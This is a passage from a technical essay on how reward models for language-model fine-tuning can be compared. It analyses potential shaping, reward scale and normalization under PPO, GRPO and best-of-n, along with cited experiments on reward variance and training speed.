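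That standard is reasonable when the score measures what the developer wants, as when a program checks whether an answer is correct. It is harder to defend for a learned reward model, because its scores may not be valid far from the reference model. A policy that moves further from the reference model may then score higher without being better.

If the training procedure uses a fixed β, scale matters even to someone who doesn't care about the penalty. Training on (1, 0) when the true reward is (5, 0) loses 1.31 points, not counting any penalty, because the smaller scores are too weak to move the policy far from the reference model.

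## What ignoring potential shaping means for text

Besides scale, the main difference between rewards that EPIC, DARD and STARC ignore is potential shaping. Most reward models score only finished responses and seem to have no shaping to ignore. But some score every step, models trained by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) imply a score for every token, and some developers now add shaping terms on purpose. Whether these rewards are equivalent to a whole-response score depends on how the potential is defined at the end of a response.

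### The end of a response

Without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel, so shaping changes the total reward of a response to prompt x by

Φ(finished response) − Φ(x)

If Φ has the same value for all finished responses, this is a prompt-only shift, which changes neither the preferences nor the tuned policy.

If Φ can differ between finished responses, shaping can turn any reward into any other. Suppose r₁ scores a helpful answer 1 and an insult 0, and r₂ does the reverse. Let Φ be −1 for the finished helpful answer, 1 for the finished insult and 0 for all unfinished text. Shaping r₁ with this potential gives r₂.

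Potential shaping can also turn any token-level reward into any other, because each text has only one history. In a maze, shaping must add the same total to every route from the start to a given cell, which limits how it can change the reward. This limit doesn't apply to text, where "The cat sat" can only come from "The cat". Setting Φ at each text to the total difference between two rewards on the way there makes one a shaped version of the other. A distance that ignored all such shaping would therefore be zero for every pair of rewards.

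The discounted theory avoids this if the end is modeled as a state that the agent never leaves, where every further step earns zero. Shaping adds γΦ(end) − Φ(end) to the reward for each of those steps. For that reward to stay zero when γ < 1, Φ(end) must be zero. When γ = 1, the added amount is zero whatever Φ(end) is, so the condition Φ(end) = 0 has to be stated separately.

Rafailov and colleagues define two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ by undiscounted shaping with any potential. Taken literally, this definition makes all rewards equivalent. Their theorem about the rewards that DPO can represent assumes the missing condition, that every terminal state has zero value. *TACO* (2026), which describes a way to train language models to use tools, includes the same condition in its statement of the shaping theorem.

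The condition is easy to break in practice. The process signal in *TACO* is the change in a probed answer's correctness from before a tool call to after it. Unless a later term subtracts the potential after the call, a response that was wrong before the call and right after it earns one point more than a response that was right all along, although both end with the right answer. *TACO* claims that the theorem supports the form of the signal, but claims no guarantee for the whole training procedure, which normalizes rewards over groups of responses and uses a probe that only approximates the value of a state.

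Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, make a stronger claim. They combine a verifier's verdict v, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a "thinking reward" t for the quality of the reasoning:

reward = v × (1 − α + α × sigmoid(t))

The sigmoid squeezes t into the range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2 in the paper's experiments. The paper says this preserves the set of optimal policies. But its proof uses the thinking reward as a potential and sets it to zero at the prompt, so the total shaping is the score of the finished response, which the end condition forbids.

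For example, two correct responses with thinking rewards of 0 and 2 earn combined rewards of 0.90 and 0.98, so only the second is optimal, whereas the verifier alone gives both 1. A weaker claim does hold, namely that any policy that is optimal for the combined reward always answers correctly if that is possible. This suits the method's purpose of favouring better reasoning among correct responses, since a truly invariant reward would make all correct responses equally optimal. A model that can't always be right, though, may face a trade-off between accuracy and style. Being right 85% of the time with nearly perfect reasoning scores earns about 0.85, more than the roughly 0.80 earned by being right every time with the worst reasoning scores.

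### Mismatched discounts

Shaping must also use the same discount as the return. Suppose a developer adds γΦ(next text) − Φ(current text) with γ below 1, but trains on the undiscounted total, as is usual for text. With a potential of zero at the end, the shaping over a response of T tokens sums to

−Φ(x) − (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the partial responses. The second term depends on the response, and especially on its length. If γ is 0.99 and the potential stays near 10, each additional token costs about 0.1 points.

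*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how much of a response remains. It proposes using the predictions as a potential for policy-invariant shaping, but leaves experiments with reinforcement learning to future work. The target is −(1 − γⁿ) when n tokens remain, so the value is close to −1 far from the end and rises towards 0. If the shaping term and the return use the same discount, this shaping can speed up learning but can't make the optimal policy's responses any shorter. If only the shaping term is discounted, it rewards length, because the potential is negative. With γ = 0.999 and exact predictions, a 10,000-token response earns about 8.6 more points from shaping than a 1,000-token response to the same prompt.

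Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, state both conditions: a matching discount and a terminal potential of zero. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a discount in the shaping formula but not in the KL-regularized objective, and says that shaping guarantees an unchanged optimal policy. For that objective, the guarantee holds only if γ = 1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, makes no claim of invariance, because its rewards lack the discount correction. It warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs.

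The choice of discount is also a problem for STARC, because its theorems assume a discount γ strictly between 0 and 1. Using 0.99 for text would multiply the final score of a 500-token response by 0.0066, which greatly changes the task. A discount of 0.99999 would preserve 99.5% of the score, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the soundness argument would be 100,000. The geometry behind the theorems requires finite returns, not discounting, so the theorems probably extend to responses of limited length, with the maximum length replacing 1/(1 − γ), although Skalse and colleagues do not prove this.

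### EPIC and DARD on text

EPIC averages rewards over pairs of independently drawn states, so for text it needs a reward for going from "The cat" to "Dear Sir". A reward model scores a text and has no separate input for the text that came before it, so someone has to decide what reward to assign to such a transition. The EPIC distance depends on that decision.

One option is to give the jump the score of the text it leads to. Canonicalization then only subtracts a constant, as it does for any reward that depends only on the state entered, and EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between raw scores pooled over all prompts. EPIC then counts a shift in scores as a difference even if the shift depends only on the prompt. This is because EPIC is meant to cover every environment, and an agent that could jump between prompts would go to the one with the largest shift.

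Under this option, the result also depends on whether the comparison includes the transitions before the last one in each response, which earn zero. Suppose one reward model scores two 200-token responses to the same prompt 3 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 3. The correlation between the final scores is −1, but over all 400 transitions it is 0.92, because both models give zero to the same 398.

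The other option is to treat the whole response as a single action and let the reward depend only on the prompt and the response. EPIC's canonical form is then

r(x, y) − E[r(x, A)] − constant

This resembles within-prompt centring, except that EPIC draws A from the same distribution over actions for every prompt. If that distribution contains the responses to all the prompts in the comparison, the average for a question about tax law includes the scores for banana bread recipes given as answers to it. Subtracting this average removes a prompt-only shift if the model adds the same shift to the recipes' scores. But reward models learn from sensible responses, so their scores for such mismatched answers may be arbitrary.

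For example, take two prompts with two responses each. Two reward models both score each prompt's own responses 1 and 0, so they agree perfectly on these four pairs. When a response is paired with the other prompt, the first model always gives −10, while the second gives −10 at the first prompt and −20 at the second. If all four responses are equally likely as actions, the first model's average score is −4.75 at both prompts, while the second model's is −4.75 at the first and −9.75 at the second. The EPIC distance over the four original pairs is 0.63, not far below the value for unrelated rewards.

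DARD does not solve this problem. When the whole response is a single action, every action ends the episode, so knowing the transitions doesn't help. DARD also draws its actions from one distribution, which Wulfe and colleagues make broad because a policy may try many actions during training. A broad distribution is reasonable for a robot arm, but most tokens in a language model's vocabulary would turn any given sentence into nonsense.

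When each transition adds one token, DARD stays closer to real text than EPIC does. For the transition from "The cat" to "The cat sat", DARD might use comparison transitions from "The cat" to "The cat slept" and from "The cat sat" to "The cat sat down". Both are possible, but the last term in DARD's formula would pair "The cat slept" with "The cat sat down", and adding a token to one can't produce the other.

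This one impossible pairing can matter a great deal when the only reward comes at the end. Let p be the probability that a random token is the end token, and consider the final transition of a response with score r. If an impossible transition earns the score of the finished text that it arrives at, DARD's transformed reward is

r − p × r − (1 − p) × r = 0

The final score disappears, and anything left in the comparison comes from the scores the model would give to truncated responses. If impossible transitions earn nothing, the transformed reward is (1 − p) × r, which still contains any prompt-only shift. DARD's proof of invariance is correct, but it requires the shift to change the rewards of impossible transitions as shaping would. A reward model doesn't assign rewards to impossible transitions, and neither of these simple rules gives them rewards that change in this way.

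### STARC and the average score at each prompt

VAL, the canonical form that Skalse and colleagues recommend, needs no impossible transitions. Text generation is deterministic, so there is nothing to average over, and without discounting the canonical reward for adding token a to text s is

R(s, a) − V(s) + V(s followed by a)

Here V(s) is the expected final score if some fixed policy completes the text, and is zero once the response has ended. The canonical reward is therefore the token's advantage, which is how much the token raises the expected final score.

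Suppose the policy's average score at a prompt is 0.4. The first part of a response raises the expected score to 0.7, the second lowers it to 0.6, and the third completes the response, which scores 1. The canonical rewards of the three parts are these changes in expected score: 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. They sum to 0.6, which is the response's score minus the prompt's average. In general, the canonical rewards over a response sum to r(x, y) − V(x), which is the score centred within the prompt.

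The correlation is the same too, if the responses come from the policy that defines V. Let aₜ and bₜ be the advantages of token t under two reward models. Given the text so far, the advantage of the next token is zero on average, because V already is the average over possible next tokens. So the product of one token's advantage under one model and a different token's advantage under the other is also zero on average. When we multiply the centred scores of a response under the two models, only the products for the same token survive:

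E[(r₁ − V₁(x)) × (r₂ − V₂(x))] = E[a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …]

The left side is the covariance of the centred scores, and the right side is the sum of the covariances of the token-level rewards over the response. When the two models are the same, each side is a variance. The correlation, and therefore the Pearson distance, is thus the same whether we compute it from centred response scores or from the advantages of all tokens, with each token counted equally.

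As a small check, suppose responses have two letters, each equally likely to be A or B, and score 4 for AA, 2 for AB and 1 for BA or BB. The average score is 2 and the variance is 1.5. An A as the first letter raises the expected score to 3 and a B lowers it to 1, which contributes 1 to the variance. The second letter raises or lowers the expected score by 1 after an A and doesn't change it after a B, which contributes the remaining 0.5.

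This makes STARC much easier to estimate for text. It is enough to sample several responses to each prompt, score them with both models, subtract each model's average at each prompt, and correlate the differences, instead of training a network to predict V, which Skalse and colleagues propose for large environments. With k responses per prompt, using the sample average instead of the true one shrinks the covariance and both variances by the same factor, (k − 1)/k, which cancels in the correlation.

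If the responses come from a different policy, the token-level and response-level correlations generally differ. Subtracting V(x) would also leave an offset at each prompt, which can be removed by centring on the average of the actual sample. The identity also fails when a model uses tools with random outputs, because VAL averages over the possible outputs and so excludes the luck in search results that the final scores include. In that setting, the token-level calculation might be worth the extra computation.

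### Two prompts with opposite preferences

Centring can completely reverse the result of a comparison. In this example, two reward models score two responses to each of two prompts:

| | Prompt 1, response A | Prompt 1, response B | Prompt 2, response A | Prompt 2, response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 1, centred | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
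| Model 2, centred | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the raw scores is 0.98, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.10. It is this high because both models score responses to prompt 1 about ten points higher than responses to prompt 2, and that shared gap outweighs their differences within each prompt. After centring within each prompt, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the maximum. The centred result is the right one for fine-tuning because a language model controls its response but not its prompt, and the two reward models rank the responses to every prompt in opposite order.

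### DPO models and step-by-step reward models

If both reward models give one score per response, shaping can only shift the scores by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, and centring removes that shift. The fuller theory is useful when the two rewards have different forms.

DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The result still implies a reward, which is β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)], where π is the trained model and ρ the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the optimum, each token's share of this reward is

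r(s, a) + V*(s followed by a) − V*(s)

where V* is the best achievable value when the KL penalty is included. This is shaping with V* as the potential. Since V* is zero at the end, the implicit reward of a whole response is its ordinary reward minus V*(x). The offset tends to be larger at prompts where high scores are easy to get, so it varies from prompt to prompt.

Suppose a DPO model has learned exactly the preferences of Model 1 in the table, with β equal to 1 and a reference model that gives each response a probability of one half. Its implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 at both prompts. Their correlation with Model 1's raw scores is only 0.10, although both rewards lead to the same tuned policy. An analyst who pooled the raw scores would conclude that Model 1 is nearly unrelated to its DPO counterpart but nearly identical to Model 2. Centring the scores within each prompt raises the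 correlation between Model 1 and the DPO model to 1.

A DPO model and an ordinary reward model look even less alike token by token, because the ordinary model gives zero to every token but the last. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this by putting a wrong salary and a wrong job title into a summary of a post about a job offer. The DPO model's token rewards changed mainly at the wrong words. This is a single hand-made example, but it fits the theory. The token rewards resemble VAL's advantages, except that VAL uses the average score under a fixed policy where DPO uses V*. This difference affects only an offset at each prompt and how a response's total is divided among its tokens.

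Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are harder to compare because their scores can mean different things. If a step's score is the change in the estimated chance of success, the scores add up to the final estimate minus the estimate at the prompt. When the final estimate matches the outcome, this sum is the outcome reward minus the estimate at the prompt. If the score is the estimated chance itself, one has to take the differences between consecutive scores before adding them up. If the score rates only the quality of the step, it may not come from a potential at all. Ten steps rated 0.9 then sum to 9 and five sum to 4.5, so the total favours longer solutions.

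According to Wu and colleagues, process rewards are safe to maximize exactly when every action that is best by total process reward is also best by final outcome, whatever has happened so far. They note that a score based only on the latest observation can violate this condition because it leaves out earlier evidence. The condition preserves the best action but not the order or spacing of the others, so it is weaker than the end condition on shaping. With a KL penalty, tuning on two rewards that satisfy it can still produce different policies.

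Comparing models on pairs of responses to the same prompt also avoids prompt-only shifts. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested reward models on about 1,500 pairs of reasoning traces and counted how often each model chose the trace that their evaluation method preferred. Their own thinking reward model agreed with the method on 88.6% of pairs, and two process reward models agreed on 62.5% and 46.3%. Offsets between prompts cannot explain these gaps. But the thinking reward model had trained on labels from the same evaluation method, whereas the two process models had learned partly to recognize correctness, and all the traces led to correct answers. The gaps therefore show that the models reward different things, but not which is the better reward model.

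## Whether the scale of a reward model can be ignored

EPIC, DARD and STARC all give a distance of zero between a reward model and a copy whose scores are twice as large. But if the penalty weight β is fixed, doubling every score has the same effect on the tuned policy as halving β. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT worked best with a penalty weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly with 0 or 2. If the reward model's scores had been a hundred times smaller, a weight of 0.02 would have acted like a weight of 2.

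The case for ignoring scale is that it is partly arbitrary, and developers usually choose β for a particular reward model. For example, *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched over starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4, let β adapt during training, and discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20. Others rescale the scores instead, as in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which standardized each reward model's scores using the initial model's responses, then trained with the same two values of β for all of them. Either practice can remove a difference in scale before it affects the result.

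So whether scale matters depends on how the developer sets β and on what the training algorithm does to the scores.

### Fixing the KL divergence instead of β

Suppose a developer wants the policy with the highest expected score among those whose average KL divergence from the reference model is within some budget. Replacing the reward r(x, y) with c × r(x, y) + f(x), where c is greater than zero, doesn't change which policy is best. The replacement multiplies every policy's expected score by c and adds the same constant, the average of f(x), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same policies also stay within the budget, because KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward.

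The winning policy is the tuned policy whose β uses up the budget. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies that β by c. If the budget is 0.111 nats and the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of one half, β is 1 for scores of (1, 0) and 5 for scores of (5, 0). In both cases, the tuned policy gives the first response a probability of 73.1%.

Nothing else drops out. If two rewards give the same policy at the same budget, with penalty weights β₁ and β₂, the argument for fixed β shows that r₁/β₁ − r₂/β₂ depends only on the prompt. The two rewards therefore differ by one global scale, β₂/β₁, and a prompt-only shift. (This assumes that the budget is too small for the policy to give only top-scoring responses. With a larger budget, the penalty no longer matters and neither does anything below the top score.)

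Scale also doesn't matter if one compares whole curves of reward against KL divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues and *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* do. Sweeping β produces the same set of policies at any scale, so multiplying the scores by a positive constant only stretches the vertical axis. If that axis shows an independent judge's scores, the curve doesn't change at all. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers some support for this comparison. Its experiments used a second "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, and adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty seems to have affected how far along the curve a run went more than the curve itself.

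Real training meets a KL budget only approximately. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that raises β when the KL divergence is above the target and lowers it when it is below, by at most 2% per update. If the scores suddenly became ten times larger, the controller would need at least 117 updates to raise β tenfold, in a run of about 2,000.

One reason to hesitate before giving every reward model the same budget is that one model's weak preferences then move the language model as far as another's strong ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scores that hardly differ mean labellers would be almost evenly split. With a fixed β, a reward model with such scores leaves the language model nearly unchanged, which is sensible if people barely care.

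### Normalization in PPO

In PPO, the effect of normalization depends on when it happens. Developers often subtract the KL penalty from the score and train on the result. If they first divide the scores by their standard deviation σ, multiplying every score by the same positive constant no longer affects training. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that dividing by σ amounts to rescaling the penalty, because training on r/σ with weight β has the same optimum as training on r with weight βσ.

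A common alternative is to divide the advantages by their spread across the whole batch. If the penalty is already part of the reward, this rescales the penalty and the score together without changing the balance between them, so the scale of the reward model still affects the tuned policy.

Dividing by the pooled standard deviation of raw scores can also make a prompt-only shift matter. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 11 and 10 at one prompt, and 1 and 0 at another. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 5, mostly because of the gap between the prompts, so after division the better response leads by only 0.2 at each prompt. Without the shift, the scores would be 1 and 0 at both prompts, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and the lead would be 2. If β is 1 and the two responses start out equally likely, the better response gets a probability of 55% with the shift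 and 88% without it. Centring the scores within each prompt before measuring the spread avoids this.

### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and best-of-n

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, normalizes much more aggressively. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The results, called advantages, determine how strongly the update favours each response. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) observe in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or rescaling the scores leaves the advantages unchanged. Because each group is normalized separately, this holds even if the shift and scale differ between prompts. The division doesn't affect the KL penalty, which is a separate term.

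If two possible answers have scores that differ by Δ, and the better one has probability p, then in a large group the better answer scores (1 − p)Δ above average and the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Its advantage is the ratio of these, √((1 − p)/p), which doesn't depend on Δ. Vojnovic and Yun show that, as the group grows large, the final probability of the better answer has a lower bound that depends only on β. The bound works out to 1/(1 + β²), which is 99.8% for a β of 0.04, the default they cite from a widely used software library.

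The scores (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) lead to almost the same tuned policy when β is fixed at 1, but they would lead to nearly opposite policies under GRPO with a β of 0.04. EPIC and STARC give this pair the maximum distance, which would be about right under GRPO.

In groups of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so only the order of the scores matters. In larger groups, the division can change the result of training as well as its speed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses a reward with a bonus for diverse answers. For groups of four, the division moved the predicted balance between two answers from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained model with 9 billion parameters ended at 0.695.

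The division also changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. If four of eight answers are right, σ is 0.5; if only one is right, it is 0.33. The evenly split prompt gets 1.5 times the weight of the prompt with one right answer with the division, and 2.3 times without it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a "question-level difficulty bias" and remove the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group mean, which Bay and Yearick show makes it the same as RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) up to a constant factor. RLOO compares each score with the average of the others.

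With a KL penalty, the only change to the reward that has no effect on Dr. GRPO is a shift that depends only on the prompt. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to zero because a program checks the answers, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. Without the penalty, multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant has no effect either.

Best-of-n sampling involves no fine-tuning. The language model generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking within each prompt matters. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* shows that the KL divergence of the resulting output distribution from the original model's is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16, whatever the scores are.

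### A distance for each procedure

The table shows what each procedure ignores and which distance ignores the same things. D is the unnormalized distance between centred scores. For GRPO, the middle column describes the reward part of the update.

| Procedure | Changes with no effect | Matching distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β, raw scores | Prompt-only shift | D, judged relative to β |
| Fixed KL budget, or whole reward-against-KL curves | Prompt-only shift; one global scale | Pearson distance between centred scores, pooled over prompts |
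| PPO, scores standardized over the pool before the penalty | One global shift; one global scale | D between the standardized scores |
| PPO, advantages divided by batch spread after the penalty | Prompt-only shift | D, judged relative to β |
| GRPO, groups of three or more | A separate shift and scale at each prompt | Pearson distance between scores standardized within each prompt |
| GRPO, groups of two | Anything that preserves the ranking within each prompt | Share of same-prompt pairs that the models order differently |
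| Dr. GRPO or RLOO with a fixed β | Prompt-only shift | D, judged relative to β |
| Dr. GRPO or RLOO with β = 0 | Prompt-only shift; one global scale | Pearson distance between centred scores, pooled over prompts |
| Best-of-n | Anything that preserves the ranking within each prompt | Share of same-prompt pairs that the models order differently |

The pooled Pearson distance is the response-level version of STARC. The share of pairs that two models order differently is also a pseudometric. If models A and C order a pair differently, any third model B must order it differently from at least one of them, so the triangle inequality holds.

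With β = 0, the match is looser than it appears in the table, because ideal training would produce only the top-scoring response and many other changes would also be harmless. The pooled distance suits training that stops well before that point.

Using one scale for all prompts can give a very different result from using one scale per prompt. Here are three reward models' scores for two responses to each of two prompts:

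| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Model B | 10, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Model C | 10, 0 | 0, 1 |

After centring, the pooled Pearson distance is 0.34 between B and A, and 0.10 between B and C. B is closer to C because their agreement about the ten-point gap at prompt 1 outweighs their disagreement about the one-point gap at prompt 2. If we standardize each prompt separately, the distance is 0 between B and A, and 0.71 between B and C.

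Each result is correct for a different tuning procedure. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 50% and the average KL budget is 0.166 nats. Tuning with model A divides the budget evenly between the two prompts, and the tuned policy gives the first response a probability of 78% at both. Tuning with model B uses nearly all of the budget on prompt 1, and the probabilities are 88% at prompt 1 and 55% at prompt 2. With model C they are 88% and 45%, so B's tuned policy is closer to C's than to A's. Under GRPO, A and B would give identical updates, while C would push the language model in the opposite direction at prompt 2.

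### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The comparison so far has been between ideal tuned policies, which leaves out how long training takes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be very slow even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. The cause is low reward variance, meaning that the responses the current policy is likely to give to a prompt all get nearly the same score.

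In a policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, raising the logit of response y changes the expected score at a rate of π(y | x) times the difference between y's score and the average. If every probable response scores close to average, these rates are close to zero and training hardly moves the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the rates don't grow quickly once training starts. For language models in general, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as the one used for training.

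High accuracy does not guarantee fast training, because accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly, ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong but gives a high score to one good response.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a public reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by multiplying the true scores by 0.001 at half of the prompts, which doesn't change how the responses to any given prompt are ranked. Before fine-tuning with RLOO and a β of 0.05, they standardized each reward using its mean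 and standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward, flattened at half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |
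| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

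Six models is a small sample, and the correlation between variance and true gain was weaker in the other experiments. It was 0.41 with a smaller language model, 0.39 when a different reward model supplied the true reward, and 0.26 when the language model's initial training used the same data as the reward models. Variance correlated much more strongly with gains in the training reward (0.66 to 0.98), partly because the same improvement in responses raises the score more when a reward model's scores vary more across responses to the same prompt.

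Each reward in the table has a total variance of about 1 after standardization, so a reward variance of 0.63 means that about 63% of the variation is between responses to the same prompt. For the true reward, the share is only about 26%. The rest of the variation is between prompts and has no effect on the best policy. Dividing by the pooled spread therefore leaves the true reward with smaller differences between responses to the same prompt than the learned rewards have, and some of its slowness may come from this normalization.

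Razin and colleagues tried a different normalization with the smaller language model. They divided each reward model's rewards by their typical spread within a prompt, so that every reward model started with the same average variance. The variances before normalization still had a correlation of 0.94 with gains in the training reward, but only 0.28 with gains in the true reward. Because the normalization removed differences in average starting variance, those differences cannot explain the remaining correlations.

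### What normalization can and cannot repair

These experiments don't show that a distance should depend on global scale, because Razin and colleagues removed it before training. The flattened reward differs from the true one by a scale that varies between prompts, so a distance that standardizes each prompt separately is zero between the two. If the prompts have similar spreads, the pooled Pearson distance after centring would be about 0.38, so it would detect at least some of the difference.

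No distance from the true reward could have predicted that a learned reward would do better than the true reward early in training, because the true reward is at distance zero from itself. It therefore makes sense to report, next to any normalized distance, how widely each model's rewards spread across responses to the same prompt. This spread has to be measured on responses from the language model to be trained, because Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models trains a policy faster can depend on the initial policy.

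Multiplying all scores by a large number raises the variance but doesn't solve the problem. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it left the trends unchanged, and they point out that it amplifies noise in the estimated gradient too. (They also used the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a common factor would largely cancel anyway.)

GRPO would completely undo the flattening, because it divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 0.001. Razin and colleagues did not test this. Their GRPO experiments used four public reward models. For all three language models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but never the largest gain in true reward. They describe a set-up with two responses per prompt. If they also used it for GRPO, the updates depended only on which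 response scored higher, so larger score gaps cannot have produced larger updates.

Small differences between a learned reward model's scores may be mostly noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, while the real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1 at one prompt and 0.05 at another. Noise then accounts for 1% of the variance at the first prompt and 80% at the second, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation at each prompt, which puts both sets of scores on the same scale. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the error in GRPO's estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry style model.

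The choice seems to matter less when a program marks answers right or wrong. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports final accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% without the division and 52.6% with it. The difference is no larger than that between random seeds.

A distance that standardizes each prompt separately has the same weakness as GRPO. When the responses to a prompt are all about equally good, two excellent reward models may be almost uncorrelated on it, yet that prompt counts as much as one whose responses differ greatly in quality. The pooled distance gives such prompts little weight.

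## Which responses the distance is computed on

A distance between reward models is an average over some set of responses, and a different set can give a very different average. For control tasks, Gleave and colleagues advise covering all plausible transitions broadly. For text, the main candidates are:

- Responses from the preference dataset. People have already labelled them, so one can compare reward models with human judgment as well as with each other. But other language models often wrote these responses, and only the part held out from reward-model training gives a fair test.
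- Samples from the reference model. They are cheap, and fine-tuning starts from them.
- Samples from the tuned policy. Users would see responses like these, but getting them means training a policy on each reward model.
- A mixture of these.

Responses sampled from the reference model are the natural default because they need no training, but fine-tuning can make some responses far more common than they are in those samples.

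### How much more common a response can become

The factor K in EPIC's regret bound has to be at least as large as the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution is the reference model, the ratio for the tuned policy is exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it can't be lower than the value for the lowest-scoring response. The ratio is therefore at most

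exp((highest score − lowest score) / β)

If the scores at a prompt span ten times β, the maximum is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A response comes close to this maximum if it has the highest score and nearly all others have the lowest.

Razin and colleagues standardized their rewards to a variance of about 1 and used a β of 0.05, so ten times β was only half a point. Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, and K is one divided by that response's reference probability. If that response has 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half, K is about 10³⁰.

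K also limits the regularized regret, which depends on the variance of the score difference under the tuned policies for rewards between the two. If none of these policies makes any response more than K times as likely as the reference model does, this variance is at most K times the variance on reference samples. So

regularized regret ≤ K × D² / 2β

where D is the unnormalized distance on reference samples. With β = 1 and a K of 22,000, D has to be below about 0.01 to guarantee a regret of less than one point.

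Best-of-n sampling shifts the response distribution much less. A response is at most n times as likely to appear among n samples as in a single sample, so best-of-n can't make it more than n times as likely to be selected. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula that leads to the same limit. If no two responses tie, the probability of response y is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of reference samples that score no higher than y and G is the share that score strictly lower. For a rare response with the top score, this is almost exactly n times its original probability. K is then 16 for best-of-16, so the root-mean-square disagreement between two reward models can be at most four times as large on the selected responses as on ordinary samples.

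### A flaw in one response in a million

In an earlier example, the true reward was the same for all responses, but the reward model wrongly gave 20 points to one response in a million. In a more realistic version, true scores follow a standard normal distribution. The learned reward equals the true score, plus 20 points for a class of responses that makes up one millionth of the reference model's output. Whether a response belongs to this class is independent of its true score, and β is 1.

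On reference samples, the true score has a variance of 1. The bonus adds 20² × 0.000001 = 0.0004 to the variance of the learned reward. The correlation between the true score and the learned reward is therefore 1/√1.0004, or 0.9998, and the Pearson distance is 0.01.

Yet the tuned policy puts 99.8% of its probability on the flawed class, as in the earlier example.

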